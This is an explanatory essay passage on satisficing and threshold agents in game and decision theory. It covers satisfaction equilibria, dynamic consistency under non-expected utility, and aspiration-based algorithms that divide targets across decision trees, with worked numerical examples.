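Engineers have studied similar players using the concept of satisfaction equilibrium, in which every player meets its requirement. Ross and Chaib-draa (2006) proposed it in *Satisfaction Equilibrium* for agents that know little about the game beyond their own payoffs. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011), in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, developed the idea for radio devices that share a frequency band and each need a minimum data rate. In the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 3, mutual cooperation is a satisfaction equilibrium, but mutual defection is not.

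*Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks* allows players to be unsatisfied in equilibrium, provided that none could become satisfied by changing only their own strategy. If the requirement is a minimum expected utility, this is exactly a Nash equilibrium among threshold agents. The paper proves that one always exists in mixed strategies and that finding one in pure strategies is NP-hard.

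The equilibrium in mixed strategies depends on what the requirement applies to. Perlaza and colleagues require each player to be satisfied with certainty. The game between Row and Column has no such equilibrium, because in every outcome Row gets nothing or Column loses at least 3. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) gives players a utility of 1 when they are satisfied and 0 otherwise, so each maximises its chance of being satisfied. Row then wants only to match Column's choice, Column wants only to avoid a match, and in equilibrium both pick A half the time. Threshold agents would not stay at this equilibrium, because Column's expected loss is 2.25 and picking B would reduce it to 1.5.

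*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) replaces the utility threshold with a rank, so a player is content with any of its k best actions. The paper considers only definite actions. About 37% of large games have no Nash equilibrium in definite actions, but almost all large games have an outcome in which one player takes its best or second-best action and every other player takes its best. Threshold agents can also lack an equilibrium in definite actions, as Row and Column do with thresholds of 2 and −2.

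Which equilibrium would satisficing players reach? White and colleagues describe a learning rule from this literature in which satisfied players repeat their last action and unsatisfied ones choose at random. In the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 3, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so play stops only there. If unsatisfied players give each action an equal chance, getting there from mutual defection takes eight rounds on average:

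1. Let x be the expected number of rounds from mutual defection, and y the number when only one player defects.
2. A lone defector is satisfied and repeats its action, while the other player chooses at random. So y = 1 + y/2 + x/2, which gives y = x + 2.
3. After mutual defection, both choose at random. They both cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and otherwise only one defects. So x = 1 + x/4 + y/2, which gives x = 8.

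Ross and Chaib-draa found the same tendency in experiments. Their learning agents generally settled on outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse, even when these were not ordinary Nash equilibria. Lower thresholds can prevent this. For example, with a threshold of 1, both players are satisfied with mutual defection and never leave it.

### Refusing to play what the coin selects

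A mixed strategy selects an action at random, so a player may want to abandon it after seeing which action was selected. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) gives an example of a player, Alice, who overweights small probabilities. She prefers a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000, but she prefers to either one a mixture that gives her the second gamble with probability 1/17 and the first otherwise. If the draw selects the second gamble, she switches to the first. To get the mixture she wants, she has to let a device or a trusted third party choose without consulting her again.

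Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, examine when such commitment is unnecessary. They call a mixed strategy dynamically consistent if, whichever action the coin selects, the player then wants nothing else more. Their Proposition 2 says that every equilibrium strategy has this property if the player's preferences are quasi-convex and the same preferences apply before and after the coin toss. (In another of their models, based on Machina's work, the later preferences depend on the risk already borne.)

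A threshold agent's preferences are quasi-convex, but the agent may still refuse to play the action its mixed strategy selects. Suppose its two actions yield 10 and 0 whatever the others do, and its threshold is 5. Choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of 5, which meets the threshold, so this mixture is a best reply and can be part of an equilibrium. But if the coin selects the action that yields 0, the agent will refuse to play it because it strictly prefers the action that yields 10.

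Dekel and colleagues assume throughout that preferences are continuous and strictly monotone, though their short proof of the proposition mentions neither assumption. With the missing steps filled in, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose an equilibrium mixture m includes an action s that is worse than some other action. Since m is a best reply, s is also worse than m.
2. Let r be what remains of m without s, with its probabilities scaled up to add to 1. By quasi-convexity, m is no better than the better of s and r, so r is at least as good as m. It can't be better, because m is a best reply. So r ties with m.
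3. So m mixes r, which is as good as m, with the worse s. Continuity and strict monotonicity rule this out for quasi-convex preferences, by the same argument that closed the gap in Green's proof about trades.

In the example, s is the 0 and r is the 10, and r ties with the fair mixture, as step 2 requires. Step 3 fails because it needs strict monotonicity, and the agent is indifferent to a slight improvement to the 0.

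A refusal, like any upward deviation from a plan, always raises the agent's own expected utility, but in a game it may leave another player worse off. Suppose that in equilibrium Row always picks A and Column picks A with probability 1/3. If Column's coin selects A, Column faces a loss of 6 and switches to B, where it loses nothing. Column therefore never plays A, and Row's expected win falls from 2 to 0. If Row had known Column's preferences, it would not have expected Column to mix.

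If players can't commit, the only equilibria that remain are those in which every player would carry out any action its strategy might select. A threshold agent therefore uses only acceptable actions if any are available against the others' strategies. Dekel and colleagues discuss a proposal by Karni and Safra to let players consider only strategies they would carry out. Under this restriction, the usual existence proof requires preferences to be quasi-concave, quasi-convex and continuous. The proof still fails for threshold agents because their restricted reply sets also jump. In the project example, the set still shrinks from all mixtures to a single action when the partner's chance of lending reaches 0.5.

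But threshold agents never refuse to carry out the maximisers' equilibrium. A maximiser mixes only actions that share the highest expected utility, so no other action is worth more than the one the coin selects, and a threshold agent has no reason to refuse it. Since maximisers always have an equilibrium, threshold agents always have at least one they would carry out.

The game between Row and Column has only one equilibrium, in which both use a probability of 1/3. If Row picks A with any other probability, one of Column's actions has an expected loss above 2 and the other has one below 2, so Column refuses the action with the higher loss if its coin selects it. The same holds for Row if Column departs from 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 3, all four combinations of definite actions remain equilibria, but the share of mixed pairs that are equilibria falls from about 65%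 to 25%. In nearly all of the remaining mixed equilibria, both players cooperate less than half the time, so neither can reach the threshold and neither cares which action its coin selects.

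## Adjusting the threshold as events unfold

An agent that applies a threshold of 5 anew at every node can drift from its plan, deviate upward, or refuse to play the action its coin selected. In each case, it ignores what it would have received on the other branches of the tree. It could instead raise or lower the threshold to account for those branches.

### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that an agent that violates independence should let past risks affect its later choices. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates the underlying problem with an urn example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Drawing an orange ball pays a fixed prize, while drawing a white one lets the agent choose between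 $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

Before a ball is drawn, this is one of Allais's two problems if an orange ball pays $1 million, and the other if it pays nothing. An agent with the usual Allais preferences plans to take the sure million in the first case and to gamble in the second. If, after drawing a white ball, it ignores what an orange ball would have paid, it makes the same choice in both cases and so breaks one of its plans.

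Machina's solution is for the agent to keep the orange balls in the comparison after drawing a white one. Let V be the function by which the agent ranks lotteries at the start. At a node that it reaches with probability q, when the rest of the tree gives lottery r, it prefers p to p′ if

V(qp + (1 − q)r) > V(qp′ + (1 − q)r).

The agent made this same comparison when it chose its plan, so it never wants to depart from a plan that was optimal. This holds for any V, so, as Gul and Lantto point out, requiring consistency doesn't restrict preferences over lotteries unless we add a further condition on behaviour in trees.

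Lotito considers Machina's approach substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice. But Machina's approach better answers Thornley's objection that a resolute chooser acts against its current preferences, because Machina's agent acts on current preferences that take the past risk into account.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent values prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to, its choices in decision trees do not show that it is irrational. The threshold agent arguably fits this description, since it judges whole lotteries and may not care which outcome it gets. Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version is compatible with non-expected utility.

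### What the agent needs at each node

For the threshold agent, Machina's comparison comes down to one number. Suppose the agent reaches a node with probability q, and the other branches are worth R on average. If what follows the node is worth C, the whole plan is worth qC + (1 − q)R. This is at least t when

C ≥ (t − (1 − q)R)/q.

The right-hand side is the updated threshold. With t = 5 and a fair coin, the threshold at heads is

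- (5 − 0.5 × 0)/0.5 = 10 if tails is worth 0, and
- (5 − 0.5 × 20)/0.5 = −10 if tails is worth 20.

In the first of these trees, heads offered a choice between 10 and 5, and the agent drifted because both met its fixed threshold. With the adjusted threshold, only the 10 is enough. In the second tree, heads offered 5 or 0, and the agent abandoned its plan to take the 0. Both options now meet the threshold, so the agent can carry out that plan.

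The agent also stops refusing to play its mixed strategies. In the earlier example, when its fair coin selects the action worth 0 rather than the one worth 10, the updated threshold is (5 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 0, so the agent plays that action.

In general, an option meets the updated threshold exactly when the plan containing it was acceptable at the start. Machina's result therefore holds in full for the threshold agent. It does not require betweenness, continuity or monotonicity.

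The earlier remedy, keeping to the plan unless something else is strictly better, also prevents drift. The two remedies differ when tails is worth 20. The agent with a fixed threshold switches from the 0 to the 5, which raises the tree's value from 10 to 12.5, while the agent with an updated threshold has no reason to switch. A designer who wanted the 0 for its smaller side effects might prefer to update the threshold.

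Updating has a worrying consequence at unlikely nodes. We can rewrite the updated threshold as

t + (t − R) × (1 − q)/q,

so at a node that the agent reaches 1% of the time, each unit of surplus elsewhere lowers the threshold by 99.

| Average value of the other branches | Threshold at a 50% node | Threshold at a 10% node | Threshold at a 1% node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 104 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
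| 6 | 4 | −4 | −94 |

If the other branches are worth 6, the agent is willing to accept −94 at the 1% node, even if a sure 5 is also available there. The same tolerance lets it put a small weight on a very bad option in a mixture. Applying the threshold afresh at the node would rule out −94, so updating it instead removes a safeguard.

The updated threshold also depends on where the tree begins, so someone has to decide how far back the agent should look. Suppose the agent faced the tree where tails is worth 0 only because it had missed a 50% chance of getting 20. If the agent counts that earlier chance, the threshold for that tree falls to −10 and the threshold at heads falls from 10 to −20.

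### When another player moves first

Dekel and colleagues formalize Machina's idea for games. Suppose a player's mixed strategy selects action r, and the player considers playing s instead. In their Model 1, the player compares the original strategy with one that moves all of r's probability to s. If the new strategy were better, the original would not have been a best reply. Every equilibrium strategy is therefore dynamically consistent (their Proposition 1). This result does not need quasi-convexity, unlike their result for players whose preferences stay the same after the coin toss.

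They object that the approach conflicts with backward induction, which solves the last part of a game first and judges each subgame on its own. They describe a game of essentially perfect information in which one player maximises expected utility and the other does not. Under Machina's approach, the game has three equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players.

The threshold agent runs into the same difficulty when a rival is deciding whether to enter its market:

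| What happens | Agent gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 8 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the agent shares the market | 6 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the agent starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If the agent applies its threshold of 5 again after the rival enters, it shares the market, because only sharing, which yields 6, meets the threshold. The rival foresees this and enters.

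With an updated threshold, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent plans a price war and the rival stays out. The agent's plan is worth 8, so it is acceptable. If the rival enters by mistake 1% of the time, the threshold after entry is (5 − 0.99 × 8)/0.01 = −292, so the agent is still willing to start the price war. Entry followed by sharing remains an equilibrium, because the threshold stays at 5 when entry is certain.

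What the agent will accept after entry therefore depends on how likely entry was, even though the options and payoffs from that point on are the same. If the rival believes the threat of a price war, the agent gets 8 instead of 6. If the rival enters anyway, the agent may carry out the threat, which leaves both with nothing.

### Dividing the threshold between branches

So far, R has been given, but it often depends on what the agent plans to do on other branches. In the tree where a fair coin leads to a choice between 10 and 0 on either side, the updated threshold at heads is 0 if the agent plans to take the 10 after tails, and 10 if it plans to take the 0. The agent still has to coordinate its choices, because if it assumes at each node that it would have taken the 10 at the other, it can take the 0 at both, which is the unacceptable plan from the discussion of recombination.

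The agent can do this by giving each node a target in advance, with the targets averaging at least 5 when weighted by the chance of reaching each node. Any choices that meet the targets then form an acceptable plan, so the agent can choose at each node separately. If the targets are 5 and 5, the agent must take the 10 after both heads and tails, or mix the options so that the average at each node is at least 5. If the targets are 10 and 0, it must take the 10 after heads but can choose either option after tails.

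In exchange, the agent gives up some acceptable plans. No pair of targets permits both (10, 0) and (0, 10), because each target would have to be 0 or lower, which would make their average too low.

### Passing a target forward

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and collaborators have developed algorithms that divide a target in this way as the agent acts. The 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues, which introduced the "counteracting" actions described earlier, calls these targets aspirations. It assumes a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. With one quantity and an exact target for its expected total, the method works as follows:

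1. Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can get from each state and after each action.
2. In its current state, it gives each candidate action a target of its own, as close to the state's target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks probabilities that make the candidates' targets average out to the state's target, then draws an action.
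4. It sees which state comes next and gives that state a target at the same relative position in its range. If the action's target was three quarters of the way from the lowest total to the highest, so is the new state's target.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the process ends, remembering only the current target.

Suppose a fair coin leads to a choice between 10 and 0 on heads, and between 8 and 2 on tails. Depending on the agent's choices, the expected value before the toss is between 1 and 9, so a target of 7 is three quarters of the way up that range. The agent keeps the same proportion after the toss, so its target becomes 7.5 on heads and 6.5 on tails, which average 7. In either case, it meets the target by taking the larger amount with probability 3/4 and the smaller amount otherwise.

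The updated-threshold formula gives the same target for heads, (7 − 0.5 × 6.5)/0.5 = 7.5. But R is now the target for tails, so the agent doesn't need to know what it would have chosen after tails.

Step 4 preserves the expected total because an action's lowest total is any immediate gain plus the average of the lowest totals in the states that may follow, and its highest total is calculated the same way. So if the total in each of those states is the same fraction of the way from its lowest to its highest, the action's expected total is also that fraction of the way from its lowest to its highest.

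Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm also meets the convex target sets described earlier, provided that some policy can reach the set and the agent has a correct model of its environment. For these sets, the algorithm moves a central point as in step 4 and gives the next state a copy of the set around the new point, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit the state's range. It could instead cut off the parts that don't fit, which would leave the agent more freedom later but make the sets more complicated and probably slower to compute with.

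The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the work at each step is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. For d quantities and a target set of the simplest shape, it grows roughly as d⁴.

The agent needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target set, and there is no proven limit on how long finding them takes. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number of policies the agent must try grows in proportion to d. In 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8, the agent tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average. For a single quantity, the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals are enough, and the agent can find them with two backward passes. It can then handle the ten-node tree without comparing 1,024 plans.

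*Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a project that Heitzig supervised, adapts the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and reports promising preliminary results. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of forward pass in processes that can continue indefinitely. The target is a pair of numbers, the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost. At each step, the agent splits the pair into new targets for the possible next states. The policy's expected reward and cost equal the original target exactly, and the agent again stores only the current target.

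An agent that cares about the total it actually gets needs a different update. *R2L* (2025) studies agents that maximise the probability of exceeding a given total, and tracks how much each agent still has to earn. Suppose such an agent needs a total of 5 and a coin toss has just given it nothing. It still needs 5, whatever the other side of the coin would have given. By contrast, if the other side was worth 10, a threshold agent that has updated its threshold to 0 needs nothing more.

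### Exact targets and intervals

Although the updating is similar, an agent that aims at an exact value or a bounded interval does not have betweenness preferences. Suppose its options are worth 0 and 10, and it accepts only lotteries with an expected value of exactly 5. It rejects both options, so they tie, but it accepts a 50-50 mixture of them. With an interval from 4 to 6, it accepts any mixture that gives the 10 a probability between 40% and 60%. In both cases, the agent ranks some mixtures of two tied options above the options themselves, which betweenness forbids.

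Betweenness fails because some unacceptable lotteries have lower expected utility than the acceptable ones and others have higher. More generally, suppose an agent accepts lotteries whose expected utility falls in some set of values. Betweenness requires that neither the set nor the values outside it have a gap, so the agent must accept everything, accept nothing, or set only a minimum or only a maximum.

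When these agents reject values that are too high as well as values that are too low, they also lack the threshold agent's protection against strict reversals, because no maximiser shares their strict preferences. Suppose tails pays 0, heads offers a choice of 10 or 5, and the agent wants exactly 5. At the start, it strictly prefers the plan to take the 10, which is worth 5. If it applies the same target again after heads, it strictly prefers the 5. A threshold agent can avoid a reversal by keeping to its plan when it is indifferent, but this agent can keep to its plan only by updating its target or acting against its current preference.

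Dekel and colleagues describe a related problem. Someone who prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results will want to toss again once the coin lands. If heads yields 10 and tails yields 0, an agent with a fixed target of exactly 5 would keep tossing for as long as it could. If the agent updates its target, the target becomes exactly 10 after heads and exactly 0 after tails, so it keeps what it has. Machina's approach thus makes even an agent that violates betweenness dynamically consistent.

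A threshold agent can become an agent of this kind partway through a tree. Dima and colleagues point out that their algorithm may start with a requirement of "at least e" and later replace it with a bounded interval. Suppose a fair coin pays 5 on tails and offers a choice of 20 or 0 on heads, and the requirement is at least 5. The whole tree is worth between 2.5 and 12.5, so the acceptable interval runs from 5 to 12.5. Its centre, 8.75, is 62.5% of the way up the tree's range, and the same position in the range at heads is 12.5. An interval of the same width centred there runs from 8.75 to 16.25.

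After heads, the agent must therefore take the 20 with a probability between about 44% and 81%. It is not allowed to take the 20 with certainty, although the updated-threshold formula would allow any option worth at least 5. Dima and colleagues note that this makes the agent avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

For a single quantity, they also mention a variant that moves both ends of the interval the way step 4 moves a point. The lower end is 25% of the way up the tree's range and the upper end is at the top, so the interval at heads runs from 5 to 20. This matches the updated threshold, and the agent's preferences at heads satisfy betweenness again.
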